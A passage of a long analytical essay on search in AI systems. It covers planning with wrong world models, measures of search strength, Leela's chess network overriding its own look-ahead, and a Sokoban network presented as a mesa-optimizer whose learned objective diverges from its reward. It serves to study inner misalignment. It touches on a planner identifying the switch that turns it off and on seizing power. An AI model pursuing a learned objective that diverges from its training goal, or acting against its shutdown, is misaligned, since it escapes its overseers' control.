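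The search method matters too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared random sampling with gradient descent on a maze. Gradient descent found plans that did very well in the model but failed in the simulator, while the plans found by sampling did almost equally well in both. Tian and colleagues also found no losses when they used sampling on a maze with the same kind of model, so sampling alone cannot explain the trouble on the wall task.

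### Remedies

One common remedy is to train several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, scores a plan as

score = Σ γ^t × (reward − c × safety cost − u × disagreement)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions, and c and u set the size of the penalties. If u is 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4 scores 6. It ranks below a plan with a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1, which scores 7.

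Tian and colleagues tried this and several other remedies on the wall task:

| Remedy | Success after the full search |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Check each plan against its own predictions | 76% |
| Correct the position records and retrain | 82–85% |

The disagreement penalty catches only errors that the models do not share. Models trained on the same wrong records may well agree on a wrong answer.

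The check in the fifth row uses a small extra network to estimate how much total movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalizes a plan that uses a different amount. This closes most of the gap to the corrected model without anyone having to know what was wrong with the data. But on one task where the planner had few such failures, success fell from 67% to 52% with the check.

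Designers can also give the search less freedom. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), a separate robot-control network proposed eight action sequences, and a world model was used only to choose among them. This raised success on 16 simulated tasks from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or motions, the robot almost always failed with or without the world model, because none of the proposed sequences was good.

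### When the model is not the problem

Alrasheed and colleagues also planned with a world model alone, looking five steps ahead. This did badly on distant goals, but compounding prediction error doesn't seem to be the main cause, because planning did about as badly when they replaced the model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. With the simulator, success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model's success rate at twenty steps was 40%.

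The problem was how the planner scored its candidates. It gave the best scores to those that brought the scene closest to the target picture within five steps, but a robot may have to move its gripper away from the final position before it can grasp anything. Looking further ahead helped here, even with the same amount of computation. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, because a shorter horizon helps only when the model's errors would do more harm than the loss of foresight.

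Putting in a perfect model is a good way to tell a wrong model from a wrong objective. If the behavior comes right, the model was at fault, as on the wall task, where corrected data roughly doubled the success rate. If the system goes on doing the wrong thing, the fault is somewhere else, such as in the objective or in the shortcut that the search uses to score progress toward it. For safety, the difference matters most when the model improves:

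| | Wrong model | Accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended objective** | Fails or causes accidents, and better information helps | Does what people wanted |
| **Wrong objective** | Fails, causes accidents, or is useful by mistake | Competently does what nobody wanted |

Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that cleans only because it has a false belief about dirt. This robot belongs in the lower left, and a more accurate model of the world would move it to the lower right.

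### Flailing, accidents and competent pursuit

A wrong model can lead to three quite different results, and only one of them is reassuring.

The system may act without achieving anything. In an example from *pico-WAM* (2026), two learned models each chose from the same 256 candidate 12-step plans for moving a block, and neither chosen plan moved it. A system that fails like this at everything is not a threat, whatever its objective.

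A robot that plans with a wrong model may also cause damage by accident. In one example from Tian and colleagues, a robot arm dropped a cube far from its target, although the model had predicted success. That does no harm in a simulator, but a real arm might have been holding a glass jar. The planner gives no warning in such cases. In every case where the researchers could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, the model had rated the failing plan higher. A robot can also do damage on the way to reaching its goal, if its model leaves out an obstacle such as a glass table.

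The survey *World Models* (2026) describes planners that must respect hard safety limits even when the model is wrong. One method estimates the model's uncertainty and allows only policies that are likely to stay within the limits. This guards against accidents only if the limits cover the right things and the uncertainty estimates are sound.

Finally, the system may pursue its objective competently despite the model's errors, because an error changes the planner's choice only if it changes which plan ranks first. If one plan is worth 10 and every other plan at most 5, a model that misjudges each by up to 2 will still lead to the right choice. MuZero is an extreme case. It plays very well, though its model is trained to predict only rewards, values and moves, not what the screen will look like. On seven of Alrasheed and colleagues' tasks, using an imperfect world model to choose among proposed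 actions gave 82% of the improvement that a perfect simulator gave.

Of the possible results of planning with a wrong model, competent pursuit of a goal matters most to the argument that search is dangerous. A planner's false beliefs are reassuring only if they concern facts it would need in order to cause harm. Its model can be badly wrong about chemistry or the weather and still correctly identify the switch that turns the system off.

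### When the world corrects the model

Even when a model's errors affect the plan, their effects may not last. The simplest correction is to observe the world again and make a new plan. On the wall task, a planner that stopped each search after 10 rounds solved 54% of the problems with its first plan and 88% by the end of its second. The model had not changed, but the second plan started from the agent's actual position.

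Replanning helps less when the search is too short to reach the goal. In Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments, replanning after every step raised success from 23% to 30% with a five-step rollout, and from 36% to 52% with a thirty-step one. When the researchers also supplied intermediate targets five steps apart, taken from an expert's demonstration, the five-step planner reached 76%. A system that could set such targets itself would succeed much more often without a better model.

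Correcting the model itself requires new data. Janner and colleagues found that models trained on more real experience made smaller errors and generalized better to new behavior. But data from the system's own failures are not always enough. Agrawal and colleagues ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and retrained the model on the actual results. Success on the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but two other tasks did not improve. Training on slightly altered copies of the original data, chosen to make the model's errors as large as possible, worked better. It raised maze success to 98% and improved results on all six simulated tasks, without new experience of the world.

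A wrong model therefore offers lasting protection only if something keeps it wrong. The system may not learn after its release, or its mistakes may never show up in the data, as with the store that forecasts low sales, stocks too little, and then sells little because its shelves are empty. Developers have little reason to leave such errors in place, because they also make a product unreliable. Fixing them makes accidents rarer but doesn't change the system's objective.

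## How strong a search is: depth, breadth and judgement

A system with an accurate model of the world can still miss a good plan if it searches too little. Hubinger and colleagues set no minimum amount of search in their definition of an optimizer, so a program that compares two moves qualifies, as does one that compares billions. If search comes in degrees, anyone who treats it as a sign of danger has to say how much search indicates danger.

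The strength of a search depends on three things:

- Depth is how many steps ahead it looks.
- Breadth is how many options it considers at each step.
- Judgement is how well it tells good options from bad ones without looking further. In a chess program this comes from the evaluation function and, if there is one, the policy that steers the search toward promising moves.

### What depth and breadth cost

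Looking eight moves ahead in chess involves examining about 2.3 trillion positions. Pruning can cut that to about 3 million if the search tries the strongest moves first, which takes judgement about which moves are strongest.

A program can also look further by ignoring most moves:

| Moves considered per position | Depth that 1.5 million positions allow |
|---|---|
| 35 | 4 |
| 5 | Almost 9 |
| 2 | About 20 |

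The risk is that the program discards good moves. If the best move is among the chosen five 95% of the time, an eight-move line of best play has only a 66% chance of staying in the search tree.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, built a program that gave up breadth for depth. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) reports that it considered between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average and regularly looked ten moves ahead, while the best programs of the day managed five. It solved some problems that were too deep for those programs, but failed on some that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

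### Counting selection in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the size of the target that a process hits into a number of bits:

optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Getting the second best of eight is 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

The count doesn't include effort. A player who finds the best of 35 legal moves scores 5.1 bits, whether they examined 35 positions or 2.3 trillion. One reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, and another later suggested distinguishing power, which shows in the outcome, from the effort a particular search uses.

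It also uses only the ranking of outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it barely beats the worst. The post tries to weight outcomes by how good they are, but the score then depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome cannot happen.

A commenter there imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press. Measuring against what would probably have happened anyway helps a little, since a taco then scores more bits in a desert than in Berkeley. But this requires deciding how likely each outcome was by default, which the commenter thought was most of the problem.

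The count also doesn't depend on what is being searched, so a ten-bit search over chess moves counts the same as a ten-bit search over ways to break into a computer.

### A chess program made of text replacements

*A 2-ply minimax chess engine in 84,688 regular expressions* (Carlini, 2025) describes a real but very weak search. A regular expression is a pattern for finding text, and here each one is paired with an instruction for replacing what it finds. The program runs all 84,688 pairs once each, in a fixed order. It stores the chess position and everything else it keeps track of as text.

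A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The program reads the person's move and writes out every position that a legal move could have produced. If none of them matches, it prints "Illegal Move".
2. It makes a copy of its text for each move the computer could play. A replacement applies wherever its pattern occurs, so one rule updates all the copies at once.
3. In each copy it generates the person's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and keeps the score of the reply that is worst for the computer.
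4. It keeps the copy with the best remaining score and prints that board.

The second level of search takes almost no extra computation. A chess move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king open to capture, so the program already has to generate the opponent's replies to check that its move is legal. It doesn't check whether those replies are legal, because that would take a third level, so it may avoid a good move because of an illegal reply.

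Carlini's first version took about half an hour per move, and the final one takes between one and ten seconds. With 35 possible moves for each side, the program compares about 1,200 positions. Stockfish on the best hardware searches that many in less than three millionths of a second.

Carlini's program is an optimizer by the inner-structure definition, but it is harmless. Stockfish is much stronger and just as harmless, so the program's weakness isn't what makes it safe. The program shows how little search the definition requires, but not at what point search becomes dangerous.

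### When looking further does not help

A search that stops before the end of the game can't take later moves into account. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called the resulting errors the horizon effect. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example of Berliner's, in which Black's pawns are about to capture a white bishop and White's program searches only three moves ahead.

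Suppose White can delay the capture by giving up a pawn with a threat that Black has to answer. If White plays a quiet move instead, the search includes the loss of the bishop, which is worth about three pawns. If White gives up the pawn, that move, Black's reply and White's next move use up the three moves searched, and Black takes the bishop on the fourth. The program compares a loss of one pawn with a loss of three and gives up the pawn. It then loses the bishop as well, unless it can delay the capture again by giving up another pawn.

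Looking five moves ahead would expose this trick, but two delaying moves in a row would hide the loss again. Programs reduce the problem by evaluating a position only after its pending captures have been played out. Berliner argued that any program with a maximum depth would still make such errors. He was too pessimistic in taking the lack of progress in chess programs between 1968 and 1973 as a sign that the approach was near its limits. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) names deeper search on faster hardware as a key reason for the later success of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

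Deeper search can also make decisions worse on average. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that there are infinitely many game trees on which looking further ahead makes the choice more and more random, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game. In the simplest of them, whenever a player's choice matters, there is one winning move and one losing move. With an evaluation that is right about 90% of positions, Nau's assumptions give these chances of picking the winning move:

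| Moves looked ahead | Chance of the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 9 | 57% |
| 11 | 53% |

A deeper level has more positions and therefore more mistakes, and a single mistake can change the maximum or minimum at every level above it. Eventually both moves tend to receive the same score, so the program chooses at random.

The proof assumes that mistakes are independent and that the evaluation is no more accurate deep in the tree than near the top. Chess violates at least the first assumption because neighboring positions are alike. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead a few moves later. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where looking ahead hurts in chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in a sliding-tile puzzle, although Nau had earlier thought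 that chess and checkers did not have this problem. The effect is strongest when each position has many possible moves, neighboring positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation has only a few possible scores.

Nguyen and Ramanujan found the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search. They generated artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a win into a loss, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations. When every alternative to the right move lost, more search eventually led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. When half of the alternatives lost, the effect almost disappeared. This kind of search averages the results found below each move, and deep in a game where wrong moves usually lose, the averages below good and bad moves become nearly equal. In 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the right move would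 have changed the result, but they did not test whether the effect occurs in chess.

### How judgement replaces search

In most practical cases more search does help, with shrinking returns. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small network in the style of AlphaZero for two and a half days and tested it against Stockfish with different search budgets:

| Visits per move | Elo rating | Gain |
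|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

A search with 1,000 visits should win about 94% of the points against one with 100, while a search with 100,000 visits should win only 69% against one with 10,000. Part of the reason for the smaller gain may be that the larger searches explored up to 16 lines at once, and each line started without the results of the others.

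The game-playing language model that Schultz and colleagues trained gained less from search than Braun's network did. In chess, a tree search with 100 simulations added 68 points to its rating, and one with 2,000 added 340. When the model wrote out the tree itself, a larger tree also made it stronger. The two studies use different rating scales, but 68 points is far less than the 798 that Braun's network gained from its first 100 steps. A likely reason is that the language model already judged positions well. It has more than 400 times as many parameters as Braun's network. It also learned from Stockfish's scores for some 3 billion positions, so Stockfish had already done much of the searching before the model played a game.

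*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how well training can substitute for search. Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until almost no search was left.

Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the time. This matches a toy contest in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computing, and the player with the highest number wins. In that contest, doubling the draws adds one bit of selection and gives two-to-one odds of winning. Jones allowed that the match might be a coincidence.

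Since judgement and search can replace each other, it is hard to say which of them makes a system strong. An accurate evaluation can make a mediocre search look strong, and a good search can fail because its evaluation is poor. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, where they had language models write and improve search programs. They gave each new search the same evaluation as a standard search and measured how much of the gap between the standard search's score and the highest possible score it closed. If the standard search earns 0.6 and the highest possible score is 1, a new search that earns 0.8 has closed half the gap.

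For safety purposes, capping a system's search budget therefore only weakly limits its ability. Developers can recover the lost skill by training the network for longer, and the resulting system may hardly search at all.

### What training is likely to produce

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that compact programs can take a lot of computation to run. This is a reply to the argument that training may favor search because a search is compact. For example, a program that sorts ten cards by shuffling them until they happen to be in order needs very little code but about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

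Human programmers often accept such waste because their own time costs more than the computer's. A network in training has plenty of parameters, but the number of steps it can take and the memory it can use are fixed. Any steps and memory it uses to compare candidates are unavailable for producing a good answer directly. Vendrov concludes that training selects for search much less than people assume, though it might still do so on tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes. Vendrov considers evolution a poor guide here because genomes have little room, which favors compact solutions.

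Much of the discussion was about what "search" means. Vendrov meant comparing many candidates before choosing one, while John Wentworth meant any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. Wentworth pointed out that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed about people but would not call that kind of reasoning very search-like.

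Another commenter doubted that rules of thumb alone could design a steam engine without generations of trial and error. They could accept that networks won't learn search in Vendrov's narrow sense, but did not think that mattered much for safety. One reply about the mathematics was that simple behaviors correspond to more possible parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov answered that gradient descent favors functions that are small by a certain mathematical measure, and that these need not have short descriptions.

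*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes a middle position and predicts that networks use a messy mixture of rules of thumb and pieces of search. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster has no time for a proper search and relies on rules of thumb, many of which came from earlier searches. A network with a fixed number of layers is similarly limited, because each repetition of a step uses up more layers. The post notes that AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without its tree search, above the best human players, but that this does not show whether the network simulates moves.

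The post also makes the testable prediction that a network trained on knapsack problems will not rediscover a standard method for solving them. The task in these problems is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and the method solves them exactly by repeating one simple step. One reader expected that a network with enough layers would rediscover the method, and cited experiments in which a 12-layer network learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. A co-author of the post did not find those experiments conclusive, but said that they would change their own view quite a bit if the knapsack prediction failed.

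The number of layers limits search only within a single pass through the network. A language model makes one pass for each piece of text it produces and can build on what it has already written, so it can search for much longer than one pass allows. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that this would make more complicated plans possible, and the trees that Schultz and colleagues' model writes out are a small example. The case against learned search is therefore weakest for models that reason at length before they act.

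### Whether strength can set a threshold

A threshold for search strength needs a measure, and each possible measure has a serious flaw. Counting the options considered would rank Stockfish far above a burglar who considers only three or four plans. A better search can even score lower on this count because, as Vendrov remarks, a perfectly efficient search would never consider a bad option. Measuring strength in bits depends on what one assumes would have happened without the search. Skill at a task reflects training as well as search.

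*Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes focusing mostly on long-term planning, which is a better criterion because seizing power would probably take many steps. But a plan's length matters only if the plan is about the world. The post also predicts that planning ability will grow gradually as models improve, with no clear threshold.

It is hard to set a limit on search size below which a search is too weak to find a harmful plan, because better judgement reduces the number of sequences it has to try. Suppose such a plan takes six steps with 20 options each, and only one of the 64 million sequences works. A search that tries 1,000 sequences at random has a 1 in 64,000 chance of finding it. If better judgement narrows each step to two options that include the right one, only 64 sequences remain, and a search of the same size can try them all.

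Developers can therefore defend a limit on search strength for one system on one task, but not a threshold based on strength alone. They could test how often the system completes a specific harmful task in a sealed environment as its search budget grows, and then keep its budget well below the point where it starts to succeed. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against budget in this way before deploying a tree search. The test has to include small budgets, because a system that fails after a long search might have succeeded after a shorter one. Developers would also have to repeat the test whenever they train the system further.

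## Networks that plan internally and still choose badly

A system can search well and still not act on the result. An ordinary chess program always plays the move its search selects, but in a trained network, search is one of many computations that feed into the output, and the others may outweigh it. Researchers have studied how much internal plans determine the moves of two game-playing networks. The one that plays Sokoban mostly follows its plans, while Leela's chess network sometimes finds a winning move and then plays a different one.

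### How Leela's network looks ahead

Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it has computed about h4.

Altering the third move's square cut the odds of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Altering the next most important square, excluding the first move's own square and the one where the altered position differed, would have lowered 50% only to 37%.

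A second experiment traced how the information travels from h4 to g6. The network passes information between squares through attention heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues took one head in a late layer and zeroed the single weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

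Other heads link the squares that a particular piece can move between. "Rook heads", for example, connect h4 to the other squares in its row and column. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information away from the third move's square, so that the network could not compute what the piece would do there. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this had an effect as large as the one above.

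The classifier identifies the third move with 92% accuracy in Leela's network but only 15% in a copy with random weights, so it relies on something that Leela learned.

It is less clear whether the network also compares several lines, as a full search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports traces of the fifth move, faint traces of the seventh, and some evidence that the network considers more than one branch. How much the later moves matter depends heavily on the type of puzzle. A forum post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, argues against the search interpretation.

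### Puzzles that the network solves and then forgets

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek asked what the same network would play if it stopped early. They switched off every layer after a chosen one and passed what remained to the network's normal output stage. This turns each layer into a chess player, and they held a tournament among them:

| Layers used | Elo rating |
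|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
| 14 | 1,670 |
| All 15 | 2,268 |

The network's preferred move can change several times before the output. In one puzzle that it solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favor captures and later ones favor a queen check that loses the queen. After 13 layers a rook move leads with 52%, against 28% for the knight sacrifice. The sacrifice then rises to 49% after 14 layers and 88% at the output.

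In other puzzles, the winning move is the top choice at some middle layer, but the final output is a different move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network can finish these attacks even though it does not start them.

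The network solved 88.6% of a general collection of 10,000 puzzles. The paper's figures imply that it found the answer at an earlier layer and then lost it in about 450 puzzles, and never found the answer at any layer in about 700.

A sacrifice is part of the solution in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and more than three-quarters of the correct moves give check. The network played a quiet move instead in 68% of cases. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

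The network's value output, which forecasts the result, gives the player an average winning chance of only 22% in the forgotten positions. After the right move is played, the average rises to 76%. In 97% of the puzzles, the value output is better for the player after the right move than after the move the network chose.

### Whether the look-ahead had failed

The network still seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and found much the same results. The third move's square again mattered far more than most, and setting the single attention weight to zero again had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. A classifier could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

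It is harder to establish that look-ahead produced the answer the network later dropped. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which they had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after 14 layers. Cutting the weight that carries information back from the third move displaced the right move from first place in 30% of them. Cutting a similar weight in another head as well raised this to 44%. Cutting the most heavily used other weight in each of the two heads instead displaced it in only 7.5%.

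These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. Some of the middle-layer answers could still come mostly from pattern recognition. But in a large minority of the puzzles, the network demonstrably used look-ahead to find the winning move and then chose a different one.

The change comes very late. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the top choice when only the second half of the last layer was left to run.

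### A late preference for safe moves

The researchers suspected that the late layers favor safe chess. To measure this, they borrowed terms from an old version of Stockfish whose evaluation function people wrote by hand, such as the safety of a player's king or the threats against a player's pieces. For each layer they calculated

preference = Σ (probability of the move) × (change in the term that the move causes)

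Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a 70% probability and the quiet move 30% has a king-safety preference of 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 10 = −25. If the layer gives the sacrifice 20% and the quiet move 80%, the preference is 0. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favored making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

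This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They worked out which change to the network's activity would make it give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activity in the opposite direction after layer 14. On the general collection, the share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 new puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. The same push recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions had much smaller effects.

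The 71.7% should be treated with caution because the right move in a puzzle is so often a sacrifice. Making a network bolder should therefore help it solve puzzles whether or not it had already found the answer. Indeed, the intervention also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved.

A further experiment supports the idea that the network was finding the right move and then overriding it. When the researchers applied a similar push near the start of the network, the right move gained little in the middle layers, and about three-quarters of its gain came in the last layer. The push seems to work mainly by weakening the late shift away from the right move, as expected if the network had already found that move.

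### Why the training objective was not at fault

A network can also play badly because it was trained toward the wrong moves, but this does not explain Leela's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy learns to match the moves that a programmed search visits most, and in these puzzles the search favors the winning moves over the quiet ones. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which ranked first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move.

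The fault therefore lies in how the network generalized. Caution is usually good in chess, but the network also applies it in unusual positions where it is a mistake. Overall, the last layer helps far more than it hurts, adding about 600 points to the network's rating. It raises the typical probability of the right move from 47% to 80% on solved puzzles, but lowers that probability from 26% to 16% on forgotten puzzles.

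The network fails because its output depends on more than the look-ahead. This differs from planning with a wrong model, since the rules of chess are fixed, the look-ahead finds the right line, and the training objective favors that line.

A programmed search around the network corrects most of these errors. It tries the neglected moves, finds that the value output rates the resulting positions highly, and returns to them. The correction costs extra computation, as a comparison with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 14 shows:

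| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, probabilities from layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead by the search) | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Of the puzzles that the normal network solves without any search, the layer-14 version solves 77% when it evaluates one position and nearly matches the normal network when it evaluates eight. Search helps here because the value output is right about the position one move later. Search does not fix every weakness of a game-playing network, as KataGo's losses to simple tricks show.

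### A Sokoban network that follows its plan

The link between plan and action is much tighter in Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced one network's planning down to individual weights. The network has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied but was trained separately.

The network has three layers and runs them three times before each action, keeping much of its activity from one action to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the plan. They call these path channels. A high number for a square in a "box goes right" channel means that the network is going to push a box right from that square.

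Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the plan matters by erasing it. At each step, they wiped what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute those channels from a single picture of the board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.

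Changing the plan also changes the behavior. By editing the channels for box movements, the researchers could make the player take a different action of their choosing 86% of the time. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the plan in favor of the long one. Edits in the network's last layer succeeded in 99% of attempts to reroute the player and 81% of attempts to reroute a box. Random changes of about the same size succeeded in 28% and 4%.

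### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

The weights that training produced contain something close to a planning procedure and a model of the game. The network builds a plan in four overlapping steps:

1. Start. The network marks a first push next to each box and a last push next to each target.
2. Extend. Small sets of weights copy these marks to the next square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until the two paths meet. Separate, weaker weights let a path turn a corner, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight.
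3. Prune. Walls produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a path also carry negative numbers back along it, which erases the last few steps of a dead end.
4. Choose. If two channels propose different directions for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In one level, the path growing backward from the target went straight at a fork, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative numbers spread back from that second wall and weakened the path until the other branch at the fork took over and joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack and instead planned to push the box through the wall.

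In the real game, a push moves a box one square, and the weights for extending a path encode this effect. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe these weights as part of a learned model of the game. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. In the main network, the mechanism for choosing between directions appeared after less than 1% of training.

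The plans also improve when the network has more time before it moves. When the researchers showed the network the opening picture ten times before letting it move, it solved 4.7% more levels. Bush and colleagues made their network wait for five steps and found that its plans better predicted what it later did. During training, their network began to benefit from waiting when it began to form plans. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but they give examples of it forming plans for levels with more boxes and for levels where walls appear or disappear. A network that had only memorized solutions would be unlikely to do this.

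### Where the plan runs out

Planning that works in new situations can still have narrow limits. The Sokoban network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It can solve a winding zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but fails at 16 by 16. It also solves a 20-by-20 level with a dead end but fails when the researchers enlarge that level to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

This happens because the signal fades as a path gets longer. Suppose, roughly, that each square passes on 85% of the signal. After 10 squares 20% is left, which may be enough, but after 40 squares only 0.15% is left and the plan is lost. Training made the weights only strong enough for paths to last across a small board.

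Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan. In the rough picture, a factor of 1.2 raises the share of the signal that reaches the next square to 102%, so the signal survives. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 119%, so the signal grows at every square until something else limits it. The real network behaved somewhat like this. It solved the 40 by 40 level after the change, though the paper is inconsistent about the factor. The main text gives 1.4, while the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack.

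These tests on large boards also required a new output stage, because the original accepts only 10 by 10 boards. The replacement agreed with the original about 78% of the time, so the results are good evidence about the planning but weaker evidence about how well the complete network would play.

The repair shows that the network already had a procedure for planning across a large board, since rescaling some of its weights was enough to make the procedure work.

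### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

When Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimizers in 2019, they had no clear example of a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found one. The network plans its actions internally, and they argue that the strength of its activity along a path acts as a learned measure of how good the path is.

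This measure differs from the reward the network was trained on. Solving a level earned 10 points and each step subtracted 0.1, so shorter routes scored higher. But the activity along a path does not reflect its length. The network favors whichever path connects first and most strongly. Paths grow at a steady rate, so the first to connect is usually the shortest, and the difference rarely affects the network's choice.

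The researchers got the network to choose badly by writing two unfinished plans into its memory. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each plan stopped two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route's signal arrived more strongly. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter route had two, the network chose the shorter route.

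This is a real case of two objectives that lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior under unusual conditions, like wanting light and wanting to press the button that turns on the lamp. The stakes are tiny, since six extra pushes lower the score by only 0.6 points, and producing the error required an artificial memory.

It is reasonable to say that the network meets the 2019 definition if "explicitly represented objective" is read generously, but doubtful if it is read strictly. The network does search, since it generates paths, strengthens or weakens them, and selects among them. Its objective is less distinct. The researchers say only that the path activity resembles a value function, and the network favors short routes because of how fast paths grow, without any part of it scoring their length.

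On either reading, the example is little evidence that mesa-optimizers are dangerous. The only candidates the network can represent are pushes on a small grid. Its plans control its actions far more reliably than Leela's look-ahead controls Leela's, but this makes it better only at Sokoban.

### How far two board games can take the argument

The two networks differ in how much an internal plan determines what they do. In the Sokoban network, the channels that choose the next action draw mostly on the plan. In Leela's network, habits that training also produced sometimes override the result of the look-ahead. Researchers learned this by altering the plan, or what competes with it, and observing the output, because finding the plan would not have shown how much it affected the network's choices.

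Leela's failures are also poor evidence of inability. When the network misses a mate in two, modestly adjusting its internal activity or searching a few dozen positions usually produces the right move. Judging its skill by its first choice alone would underestimate it on thousands of puzzles.

Board games made these discoveries much easier than they would be elsewhere. Both networks have activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for a plan, and each puzzle has a solution to compare it with. A language model planning a piece of work has no such grid, and the work often has no single right answer. The detailed tests of forgotten puzzles also cover only one network, although the same forgetting appears in several other versions of Leela. The Sokoban network is still only partly understood. Moving the player by one square can change which plan it chooses,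 for no apparent reason, and nobody has explained what makes it switch between boxes.

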